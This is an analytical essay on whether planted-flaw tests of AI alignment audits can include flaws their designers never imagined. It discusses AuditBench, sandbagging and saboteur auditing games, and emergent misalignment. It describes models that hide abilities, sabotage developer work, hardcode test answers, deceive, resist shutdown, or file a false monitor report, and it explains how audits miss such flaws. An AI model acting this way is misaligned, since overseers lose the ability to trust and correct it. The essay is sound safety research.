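# Can red teams, search or AI systems plant test flaws beyond what designers imagine?

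## What is a planted-flaw test, and why does its designers' imagination matter?

An alignment audit is a systematic search of an AI model for tendencies that its developers did not intend, such as flattering users into bad decisions or working towards a goal that the model conceals. Developers carry out audits before they release a model. A planted-flaw test checks how well an audit works. Researchers train an unwanted behaviour, called a *planted flaw*, into a model. They then give the model to an auditor, who may be a person, a team or another AI system, without saying what the behaviour is, and record whether the auditor finds it. A model that carries a planted flaw for study is called a *model organism*, like the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

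Audits of leading models are large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the company's language models, describes about 2,600 sessions in which AI investigators probed the model, working from some 1,300 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. A separate model scored the results on several dozen dimensions. Automated tools also summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training, and experts spent more than a hundred hours on the audit. Even so, nobody can say what fraction of the model's flaws the audit found, because nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary model has.

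Anthropic asks "Did our audit catch everything?" in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, separates two measures of an audit. Precision is the share of an auditor's reports that turn out to be real problems, and researchers can check it on any model by following up each report. Coverage is the share of the real problems that the auditor reports. Researchers can calculate it only if they already know what is wrong with the model. Planting a flaw gives them that knowledge, at least for that flaw.

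This kind of test is called an *auditing game*. A red team designs a flaw and plants it in a model, which auditors then investigate without knowing what the flaw is. Anthropic introduced the game in 2025 with a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Human experts are scarce, and each can play a given game only once because afterwards they know the solution. An AI auditor can start afresh any number of times, so recent tests mostly use one.

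### AuditBench, a worked example

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 model organisms built around 14 behaviours. Six of the behaviours give the flavour:

- Animal Welfare: the model holds back information from users who might harm animals with it.
- Secret Loyalty: in discussions of policy, the model leans slightly towards Russia's geopolitical interests.
- Hardcode Test Cases: given an impossible programming problem, the model writes code that merely reproduces the expected test answers, and passes it off as a solution.
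- Contextual Optimism: the model gives researchers from Anthropic nothing but positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.
- Emotional Bond: the model steers conversations so that the user grows attached to it.
- Increasing Pep: the model becomes drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on.

Many of these flaws will be familiar to people who follow the field. Increasing Pep and Defend Objects are stranger. In Defend Objects, the model becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate things. The designers therefore went beyond textbook worries, but they still had to think of each flaw.

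All the main models start from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, which the researchers trained to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. They instilled each behaviour in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, the model trains on 3,000 example conversations in which the assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, it trains on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 supposedly showed the behaviour, but not on examples of the behaviour itself. When later prompted to be PRISM-4, it behaves as the documents describe. Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would make them easy to audit, so the researchers trained the models further not to admit it, using one of two methods. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of suppressing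 admissions make 56 models.

The auditor is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent. It chats with the target, sometimes with an extra tool, until it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments). It then narrows its findings to ten predictions, and a further model marks the run a success if any of them captures the target's true behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each combination of target and tools. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, a helper model writes many varied openings for the target to continue as raw text.

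Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an auditor that names the planted flaw and raises nine false alarms scores the same as one that names only the flaw. The figure therefore measures coverage but not precision, which is reasonable enough, since coverage can't be measured on ordinary models.

### What the catch rate is an average of

The 58% figure is an average over 14 behaviours. Treating it as the chance that this auditor would find whatever is wrong with the next model requires a separate argument.

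Suppose that a share $p$ of the flaws that real training produces is of kinds on the designers' list. Then

$$\text{catch rate in practice} = p \times (\text{rate on listed flaws}) + (1-p) \times (\text{rate on unlisted flaws}).$$

The benchmark estimates the catch rate only for listed flaws. The best score is 58%. Suppose the listed flaws are all equally common in practice and together make up half of the flaws that occur there, so that $p$ is one half. The auditor's catch rate in practice could then be as low as 29%, if it misses every unlisted flaw, or as high as 79%, if it finds them all. The value of one half is made up, because nobody knows $p$, for the same reason that nobody could count a model's flaws.

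Even within the list, the auditor's success rate varies widely by behaviour. With chat alone, the auditor in AuditBench identified Animal Welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but identified Defer-To-Users, in which the model agrees with users who are wrong, in only 17 of 64. If the designers had replaced Animal Welfare with a behaviour that the auditor never finds, the overall score would have dropped from 35.5% to about 29% with no change in the auditor.

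The choice of planted flaws affects comparisons between tools as well as absolute scores. This matters for Sheshadri and colleagues, who use their benchmark to compare tools on equal terms. One tool they tried was Petri, an open-source auditing program that expands short written instructions, called seeds, into long test conversations. Reading Petri's summaries raised the auditor's successful runs from 17 to 41 on Defer-To-Users, but lowered them from 60 to 37 on Animal Welfare. Petri's overall score was 30.9%, slightly below that of plain chat. A list with more behaviours like Defer-To-Users could have put Petri ahead.

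The same result shows that designers' imagination shapes both the flaws in the test and where the auditor looks for them. Petri's default seeds concentrate on high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, because those are what its makers had in mind. Auditors who read the summaries probed the target about a third as often as those who did not, and in half of their runs they used the probes to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which auditors working alone almost never raised. If the same people, or people who read the same papers, influence both the choice of flaws and the auditor's search, the flaws most likely to be in the test are the ones the auditor was already going to check.

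This matters because most of the effort in finding a flaw goes into thinking of it. Marks gives the example of a model that sabotages the training of its successor. Once an auditor suspects this, confirming it is fairly easy. He therefore worries that a researcher who knows what is in the test may accidentally nudge the auditor towards the answer through the wording of its instructions. AuditBench supports his view that forming the suspicion is hard. For the Increasing Pep model, Petri's summaries explicitly described the mounting enthusiasm, but the auditors classed it as sycophancy, a familiar problem, and missed the flaw.

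Llama also has quirks of its own, which the researchers did not remove. An auditor may therefore find a real problem that nobody planted and get no credit for it, because the marking model compares predictions only with the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates the rules for winning.

The tests still have value. An auditor that can find a secret loyalty, faked programming results and a habit of courting affection plainly has some general skill, and some of that skill should carry over to flaws nobody listed. How much carries over is an empirical question that can't be settled by the catch rate on listed flaws. Marks, who wants scores of this kind to guide the field, writes that it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence of progress came from model organisms, since researchers might end up with techniques that work only on them. Richard Ngo, replying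 to him, objects to the whole programme on the grounds that important science tends to bring new concepts, which a score fixed in advance cannot measure. Marks answers that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, though he grants that problems chosen in advance may stop being relevant if the field's thinking changes. Ngo's objection is too broad as a case against measurement in general, but it does apply to a benchmark whose answer key is a list of existing concepts.

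### Two failures that came as a surprise

Two cases suggest that training can go wrong in ways that nobody had listed beforehand. If it never did, $p$ would be close to one and the gap would hardly matter.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, specialised set of examples.) The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but in conversations unrelated to programming it also began to give malicious advice, act deceptively and argue that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment* and described it as surprising. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) still call it unexpected in a later *Nature* paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

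According to a summary of the *Nature* paper by Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, against none for the original model. Because the questions were selected, the 20% should not be taken as a rate for ordinary conversation. The effect also appeared in other models, including one from Alibaba, and Nature Asia notes that how the behaviour spreads from one task to another remains unclear. In the 2025 experiments, the broad misalignment did not appear when the training examples gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security. The problem came from combining insecure code with the lack of a good reason for it, and it is hard to imagine a test designer listing that combination in advance.

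The other case involves a commercial product, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic trained in business skills and in withstanding hostile AI agents. Anthropic later discovered that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and left it out when training Opus 4.8. The newer model did not show the same misbehaviour in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. But it fell for more scams, negotiated worse deals and finished with less money, making $5,787 in its better setting against $10,937 for Opus 4.7. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 was already in use when the effect was discovered, and adds that developers may not know to test for such an effect until it does harm.

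Anthropic's audits routinely score models on dishonesty, and it takes little imagination to object to a model that wants humans enslaved. People were surprised that these behaviours came from lessons in business and from sloppy code. AuditBench contains no behaviours that arose so indirectly, because its designers taught all 14 directly, by example or by description. Sheshadri and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that problems which emerge more diffusely may be harder to find.

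Researchers have since built model organisms of emergent misalignment, so the list of flaws to test for now includes that surprise. But the list grows only after something has gone wrong. Marks proposes going further by testing auditors on models whose faults were discovered in public use, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. This would usefully replace artificial flaws with natural ones, but the tests would still cover only flaws that somebody has noticed.

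### Three proposed remedies

In AuditBench, one group chose the flaws, built the auditor and tuned its tools, partly on models with six of the same 14 behaviours. Three proposals would bring in flaws from elsewhere. One is to have independent red teams, who did not build the audit method, design the flaws, in the hope that they will think of different ones. Another is to use a search, as Ye and colleagues do when they evolve ordinary-looking training datasets and keep those that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader of the data would not predict. The third is to ask AI systems to invent the flaws, on the theory that a language model may produce some that people would not think of.

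## What would escaping the designers' limit mean, and is it possible in principle?

Red teams, search and AI systems are all meant to produce flaws that the usual test writers would not have thought of. The *designers' limit* is the claim that a test can contain only flaws of kinds its designers can conceive. This sounds true by definition, and if it is, the three remedies cannot work and no experiment is needed to show that. But the word "can" covers two different conditions, and "unforeseen" is unclear unless we specify by whom.

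### Not yet thought of, or unthinkable?

Not having thought of a flaw is different from being unable to think of it however long one tries, because someone who has missed it so far may think of it next week, after reading a paper or talking to a colleague.

In a 1987 essay on war games, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". According to Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), he was explaining why strategists should play through games modelled on real scenarios and discuss them afterwards. So Schelling thought these games and discussions could help people find possibilities they would not have listed themselves.

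In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, John Stuart Mill guessed that any set of facts has perhaps a thousand explanations beyond the ones we have that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". He blamed our lack of experience of anything similar, and experience changes, so the limit need not be permanent. At the start of 2025, for example, hardly anyone would have worried that training a model on insecure code could make it malicious, but by the end of the year this was a standard worry.

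A planted-flaw test escapes the designers' limit if it contains a kind of flaw that none of its designers had thought of when they built it. This condition is weaker than requiring a flaw they could not have thought of, but it is the one that matters for the test, because a flaw they could have thought of with another month would still have been missing from their list.

### Unforeseen by whom?

Keeping the flaw secret from the auditor, as Sheshadri and colleagues do, is called *blinding*. It ensures that the auditor has no advance notice of any flaw in the test, but it does not widen the range of flaws beyond what the designers imagined.

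A flaw is unforeseen by everyone if nobody, including the designers, expected it before a model displayed it. No one can prove that, since somebody may have had the idea and kept quiet. A workable standard is that the flaw was on no published list and surprised the people who produced it. In a middle case, one team has foreseen the flaw and another has not, and independent red teams would exploit that difference.

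### Four grades of novelty

The least novel type of new flaw is a *variant*, a new instance of a kind already on the designers' list. For example, AuditBench has models with a secret geopolitical loyalty. Retraining one with a different loyalty would give the test a new model and a new answer, but no new kind of flaw. Variants can be used to check whether an auditor has simply memorised the old answers.

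An *unforeseen route* is a known unwanted behaviour with an unexpected cause. For example, Anthropic's training in business skills contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. Results from AuditBench suggest that the cause may matter even to an auditor who questions the finished model. With the best tool, the auditor found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned it from invented documents, but the tool helped much less on models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from example conversations. If two deliberate ways of teaching a behaviour can differ that much, an accidental way may also affect how easily an auditor finds it.

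An *unforeseen behaviour* is itself on nobody's list, though people recognise it as a flaw once they see it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After that model's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward had unintentionally given high scores to creature metaphors. The flaw is mostly comic, but it is hard to imagine a red team in 2025 proposing it, and users and staff easily saw that something was wrong.

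The last grade is an *unrecognisable flaw*, one that nobody would recognise even when shown it. There can be no confirmed example, because confirming one would mean recognising it. The nearest cases come from *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026). Sheahan had AI judges reread ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and work out whether the assistant had done something wrong. Some of the faults they found appeared to be imperceptible to the users. Even these fall short of the grade, because a fault that someone misses during a conversation may be obvious to a reader once it is pointed out, and most of Sheahan's published examples break OpenAI's own written rules for its models.

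Her examples also illustrate why "shown" should be read broadly. In one conversation the assistant ended eight messages in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to take the next obvious step. Each question is polite on its own, but the repetition is a flaw. Similarly, OpenAI calls a single goblin harmless, "even charming". People would recognize these flaws from the counts but not from a single reply. A flaw belongs in the last grade only if people would still fail to recognize it however it was presented, including with statistics and patient explanation.

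### A hard case: old bird names

In December 2025 Betley and colleagues, who also ran the insecure-code experiments, published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. According to Ye and colleagues, in one experiment a model trained on outdated bird names took on a nineteenth-century persona. Ye and colleagues define this as answering questions about the date, technology or recent events like a person from the nineteenth century or another historical period.

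Clearly, nobody would have had the cause on a list of hazards. Whether the behaviour was on the list is harder to judge, because that depends on how broadly one reads the entries. A model that has the century wrong will give a lot of false information, and "gives false information" is on everybody's list. But if entries can be that broad, "does something unwanted" could be one too, and it would cover every possible flaw, so no flaw could ever count as new.

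A more useful rule is that an entry covers a flaw only if someone working from the entry would look where the flaw shows. An auditor worried about false information checks medical claims and invented citations. It has no particular reason to ask where most people buy their food nowadays, one of the 81 questions Ye and colleagues use to detect the persona. By this rule, the persona was an unforeseen behaviour that also arose by an unforeseen route. It was certainly recognisable as a flaw once the model gave the wrong century for today's date.

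The Victorian persona only just counts as an unforeseen behaviour. After the insecure-code results, researchers knew that narrow training could change a model's whole character, but the characters they had in mind were mostly malicious, and this one was harmless. There is still a case for the lower grade, because a careful auditor who knew those results might have listed "takes on an unwanted persona" and asked the model whether it was a chatbot, which would probably have exposed the persona.

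It no longer does, because Ye and colleagues made it one of the eight target behaviours of their search, with a definition, a set of questions and a marking guide. Anyone who plants it today is planting a variant. The grades describe a flaw relative to what people had thought of at a given time, so they become outdated.

Whether a flaw is surprising also depends on the person. Ye and colleagues say that researchers either built the known cases of surprising training data by hand or came across them by accident. If Betley's team chose old bird names because they suspected that an old-fashioned persona would follow, then they conceived of this flaw before they planted it, even if it surprised everyone else. The bird-name result therefore can't refute the designers' limit on its own. The insecure-code result is better evidence, because the researchers reported that it surprised them.

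### The argument that nobody escapes

The case for the limit can be set out in three premises:

1. *Specification.* Someone or something specifies every planted flaw.
2. *Conception.* A specifier can specify only what it conceives.
3. *Inheritance.* New designers inherit human conceptions. Red teams get them from a shared literature, searches from objectives that people write, and language models from human text.

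Therefore bringing in a new designer only moves the limit.

"Specify" can mean two things here. It can mean describing the behaviour the model should have, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for all 14 of their behaviours. It can also mean setting up a process and accepting whatever results. Betley and colleagues did the second when they trained a model on a set of insecure programs. Among other things, the model said that AI should enslave humans, an opinion that appeared nowhere in the data.

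The argument fails as it stands because no single meaning of "specify" makes both its premises true. If specifying means describing the behaviour, the conception premise is true, since nobody can describe what they have not conceived. But the specification premise, that a planted flaw must first be specified, is then false, because nobody described the enslavement talk before it appeared. If specifying includes setting up a process, the specification premise is true, but the conception premise is false because people can set up a process without conceiving of its results. OpenAI, for example, rewarded nerdy conversation and got a model that talked about goblins.

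The argument for a limit can be partly repaired. Planted flaws are deliberate, whereas the enslavement talk first appeared by accident. Researchers who want it in a test can now repeat the procedure that produced it, but they already know what the result will be. It therefore seems that no flaw can be both deliberate and unforeseen.

People can deliberately plant a flaw without knowing what it is. Suppose a team trains fifty models on fifty odd datasets and hands them to auditors before looking at what the training did. The team intends each model's behaviour to change in some way, but has no particular change in mind. The proposal to [find flaws by evolutionary search](#) is a step in this direction. Such a test is logically possible, but marking the auditors' answers would be difficult.

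### What inheritance does and doesn't fix

The inheritance premise is true, but it does not settle what someone can build from inherited material. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to collect more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six openly available models. One of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, received a question in English about throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat, and replied in Russian. Russian and the lifeboat dilemma are both familiar, but nobody had the combination in mind, and Chowdhury and colleagues say they do not yet have a good explanation for it.

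So the premise can't support the conclusion that new designers will produce only what people have already conceived. It may support something weaker, which is that designers who learned from the same material tend to miss the same things. Suppose that a share $c$ of the flaws that training produces lies in a blind spot common to all such designers, and that each designer independently misses each of the remaining flaws with probability $m$. After $k$ designers have contributed, the share that nobody has thought of is

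$$c + (1-c)\,m^k.$$

If $c = 0.2$ and $m = 0.5$, two invented values, one designer misses 60% of flaws and four designers together miss 25%, but no number of designers gets below 20%. The fall from 60% to 25% is worthwhile even if the limit only moves. The main worry is $c$, but the argument gives no reason to think it is large.

### Do whole communities share blind spots?

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues from history that scientific communities have a blind spot of this sort. Scientists often list the rival theories, rule out all but one and believe the survivor. This is safe only if the list includes every serious rival, and in Stanford's view it usually did not in the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument using the history of mechanics, from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton and on to the present theory. At each stage, the evidence supported the later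 theories just as well, but nobody had thought of them yet. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably overlooking such *unconceived alternatives* too, and calls the inference a New Induction.

A developer who concludes that a model is sound because an audit found no flaws is also reasoning by elimination, since the auditor can rule out only the flaws it can think of. If Stanford is right about physics and biology, which have had centuries to come up with alternative explanations, this reasoning is unlikely to be reliable in a field only a few years old.

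Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, thinks the history proves much less. Stanford's detailed cases concern individual biologists. Darwin, for example, supposed that features of the parents directly cause the same features in their offspring, and did not consider that inherited material might cause both. Ruhmkorff takes up Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection that oversights by individuals do not show that a whole community, given time, will go on overlooking the same things. Other scientists soon filled the gaps that Stanford describes.

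Stanford answers that the supply of serious alternatives appears to have no definite bounds, so a community can keep finding them without ever finishing. Ruhmkorff replies that the history contains no evidence for this, just as people's failure to notice tigers does not show that there are probably always tigers nearby. If serious alternatives were few, and scientists were bad at thinking up theories but good at comparing them, every abandoned theory would still have lost to one that nobody had conceived when the abandoned theory was first accepted, and the history would look the same. The sample is also biased, because when theories of the same thing succeed one another, all but the latest are bound to count as mistaken.

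In terms of the formula, Stanford has shown that $m$ is high but still needs to show that $c$ is high. Ruhmkorff grants that anyone who fully believes a theory because its rivals have been eliminated must still give some reason to think that no serious alternative is missing, and that nobody has given one. He does not claim that $c$ is low. A developer whose audit found no problems must also give such a reason, and nobody has given one in that case either.

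The comparison with science fails in two ways. First, Ruhmkorff's optimism depends on a community having decades to work, whereas an audit has to finish before the model's release. OpenAI first clearly saw the goblins in November 2025 and retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but by then GPT-5.5 was already in training with the habit in its data.

The other difference is more encouraging, because researchers can train thousands of models and look for surprises, while historians can't rerun the history of physics to see how many theories it missed. The list of famous training surprises is a biased sample, like Stanford's, because people seldom write papers about the absence of surprises. Earlier work had reported about 90 datasets with surprising side effects, and a systematic search by Ye and colleagues produced 6,575. They conclude that the earlier cases were samples from a large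 unexplored region rather than a coincidence, which suggests that unforeseen routes are plentiful.

This is weak evidence about unforeseen behaviours, since Ye and colleagues chose all eight target behaviours in advance. WeirdChat is more relevant, but its searches targeted broad categories such as harm to users, bad advice and misinformation, and much of what they found is a variant of something familiar. A model that encourages self-harm is appalling, for example, but that is not a new kind of flaw. The Russian reply to the lifeboat question may be a new kind. Nobody has yet counted how many of the 1,300 patterns would have been missing from a well-informed auditor's list, and we would learn more about $c$ from that count than from the history of mechanics.

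*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* asks what it means to say that scientists failed to conceive a relevant theory, and finds no simple notion of relevance that leaves the induction as strong as it looked. Counting failures to imagine flaws would meet the same difficulty, because the number depends on how broadly one reads the list, as the bird names showed.

### The scoring limit

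A defender of the designers' limit can accept all of this and still have a good argument. Even if some process produces a flaw that nobody foresaw, somebody has to recognise and describe it before anyone can mark an audit right or wrong about it. We can call this the *scoring limit*. Without descriptions of the flaws in the fifty mystery models from the earlier example, nobody could score audits of them.

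In a study by Ye and colleagues, machine-learning researchers' scores depended heavily on which answers counted as correct. Each participant read datasets and guessed which of eight behaviours each dataset would induce in a model. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, participants were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. After the study, Ye and colleagues discovered that many of the datasets induced several of the behaviours. Two thirds of the 64 datasets made the model resist being shut down, though the search had aimed for that behaviour in only eight. Counting any induced behaviour as correct raised the score for the same answers to 63%, and the score for random guessing to 50%.

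The process had produced behaviours its designers did not intend, but even the revised key covered only the eight behaviours for which the researchers had written questions and marking guides. If a dataset had also made the model obsessed with goblins, no participant could have said so and no marker could have given credit for it.

The scoring limit is a serious obstacle, but it is looser than the designers' limit because it depends on what people can recognise, which is a good deal more than they can think up. Ruhmkorff similarly suggests that scientists are better at comparing theories than at generating them. People at OpenAI could object to the goblin habit without having imagined it first. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics, and the check measured what had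 been a vague annoyance. Later, a search of GPT-5.5's training data added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

Turning recognition into a usable marking guide takes work. Chowdhury and colleagues began with draft guides and used automated search to look for responses that matched them. Under one early guide to self-harm, advice to put ice on the skin counted as harmful. People then labelled which responses really showed the behaviour, a language model revised the guide wherever it disagreed with their labels, and the cycle repeated until the guide and the labels matched consistently. The final definition therefore came after people had judged specific cases. A test could build its answer key in the same order, by planting flaws first and describing them later.

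AI systems may extend what people can recognise. Sheahan did not tell her AI judges which faults to expect, and they still picked out known differences between successive OpenAI models from the text of conversations alone. More capable judges also agreed more closely with human experts about how serious a fault was. But the method starts from conversations in which the user's mood deteriorates, so it is poorly suited to catching a model that keeps its users happy by flattering them. Human experts also supply the labels, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well the judges do on faults that the experts would miss.

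Some labels don't require a list of possible flaws written in advance. If researchers train one copy of a model with a batch of data and another without it, any difference between the two is an effect of the data, even if nobody anticipated it. Somebody must still decide what to compare and whether the difference is unwelcome, but that is easier than predicting what might go wrong.

In principle, a test can escape the designers' limit. It can contain routes and behaviours that the designers did not foresee, and people can grade audits on these once they have seen what the models do, but people cannot grade audits on unrecognisable flaws, whoever or whatever designs the test.

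Marking after the fact will tend to overstate an auditor's coverage of unforeseen flaws. When an auditor reports something nobody planted, researchers can investigate and give credit if the report holds up, but they cannot deduct marks for a flaw that nobody has noticed.

Using several auditors helps, because each can expose what another missed. The overlap between their findings can also be used to estimate how many flaws exist, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. Suppose one auditor finds 20 genuine flaws in a model, another finds 15, and 10 are common to both. The second auditor caught half of what the first found. If it caught half of all the flaws, the model has about 30, of which the two auditors together have found 25. But the calculation assumes that the auditors miss flaws independently. Auditors who learned from the same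 papers will overlap more than chance would predict, so the estimate will be too low.

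## Do independent red teams think of different flaws?

An independent red team widens a test only if it thinks of kinds of flaw that the builders of the audit method missed. Hiring outsiders does not guarantee this. One could check by asking several teams to list possible flaws and comparing the lists, but there appears to be no published experiment of this sort. Two recent auditing games come closest, but both fixed the kind of flaw in advance. The available measurements of how often people working separately make the same mistakes come from software engineering in the 1980s.

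### A game with one announced flaw

*Sandbagging* is hiding one's abilities during a test. If a model sandbagged on tests of dangerous skills, its developer could release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a red team built five models and a blue team of auditors had to say which were sandbagging, and on which tests. The players came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and from FAR.AI, a research organisation.

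Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged by imitating a weaker model unless the input contained a cue that only the red team knew. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on computer-security puzzles. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits as decoys. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning.

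The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was at least 90% confident that each of the innocent models was sandbagging, and it concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. It then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, which raised its score to two out of five, one fewer than it would have scored by calling all five innocent.

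The third innocent model, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the blue team already had as a trusted reference, with added layers that did nothing. The blue team finished 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging. They may have exaggerated their confidence, since winning required at least 90% confidence on every sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues also warn that one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier trial round, are too few to estimate detection rates.

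The red team clearly won, but the game did not test its imagination. The auditors knew that they were looking for sandbagging before they received any models. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, say in an informal commentary that the task was to weigh the evidence for or against a hypothesis set in advance. The red team could choose how to hide the flaw, which tests to include and what decoys to add, but the flaw had to be sandbagging. Both of its sandbaggers were therefore variants of a flaw that was already well known.

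Jordan Taylor, at the institute, built Oak, while Dillon Bowen and Chris Cundy, at FAR.AI, built Cedar. Both halves of the red team started from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained it to imitate the same smaller model. Taylor and Bloom consider this a limitation because it made the sandbaggers less diverse, and they write that more communication between the halves could have prevented it.

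The two halves of the red team worked partly apart and still made the same choice. The proposed remedy is for them to talk more, although people usually expect separation to keep teams different. I would read little into a single coincidence, but the likely causes of this one are ordinary. The trial round had shown that imitating a real weaker model hid the flaw better than the alternative, and both halves could learn from that. Llama 3.3 70B is also a popular choice, and Sheshadri and colleagues used it for AuditBench too. Separate teams that know the same results and use the same tools will often converge without copying each other. The red team started on a third sandbagger, Willow, using a different method, but did not finish it in time.

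The red team was also only partly independent of the auditors. All the auditors and half of the red team worked at the AI Security Institute, and Taylor both drafted the rules and built Oak. The institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes the contest as one between two internal teams.

### Anthropic's saboteurs

A month later, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reported a game in which Anthropic supplied both sides (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work done for the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade an audit. They added two benign versions for comparison.

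An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 written instructions, using the same settings as Anthropic's real audits. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in those audits, then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident that each of the three saboteurs was trying to sabotage the company. The agent alone exposed only one of them. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but its averages and overall summary obscured them because all five models misbehaved in various minor ways.

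The difference between five out of five at Anthropic and two out of five in the sandbagging game can't show that a company's own red team is too gentle, because Taylor's red team hid its flaws and Treutlein's deliberately did not. Neither game shows whether a separate team would propose other kinds of flaw. In the Anthropic game, Bowman knew that he was sorting saboteurs from innocent models, and the agent already scored every transcript for the planted flaw, unprompted sabotage of Anthropic.

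Nobody had planted the behaviours that came as surprises in this game. The benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released versions of Claude, apparently as a side effect of their extra training, and one of them gave a plainly false report while acting as a monitor. The saboteurs also did damage in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. Bowman found many of the incriminating transcripts through a catch-all score for bizarre behaviour, which doesn't require anyone to have named the flaw.

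There are also small signs that researchers at the two organisations think alike. Treutlein and colleagues' first suggestion for making the test harder is subtle sandbagging, which is close to what Taylor's red team had just planted. The field is small, too. Marks, for instance, advised on the sandbagging game and co-wrote the Anthropic study. Teams described as independent can differ in little more than their employer, though none of this proves that an outside team would repeat an insider's list.

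### Programmers who worked apart and failed together

Software engineers once hoped to make programs safe through *N-version programming*. Separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works well if different versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

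Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening would not remove mistakes the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

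The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson calculated that the observed number was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected one, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

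About half of the 45 faults they found involved more than one program. Some of these were failures to think of a case, which is close to what happens when a red team leaves a flaw off its list. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer provided for only one of these angles. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers.

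Students with different backgrounds still made some of the same mistakes. Those who already had degrees had them in mathematics, computer science, astronomy, biology, environmental science, management science and physics. In the first analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs.

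Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some of them of misdescribing it. The main result has held up. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's 2001 review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*, calls the evidence against independence overwhelming and mentions similar results from later experiments.

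The comparison with red teams is imperfect. Unlike a program, a list of possible flaws has no specification or right answers. The students also had to solve one set problem, while an unrestricted red team can choose what to pursue. But the students' mistakes show that people working separately, carefully and in good faith can still overlook the same things.

### Why working apart is not enough

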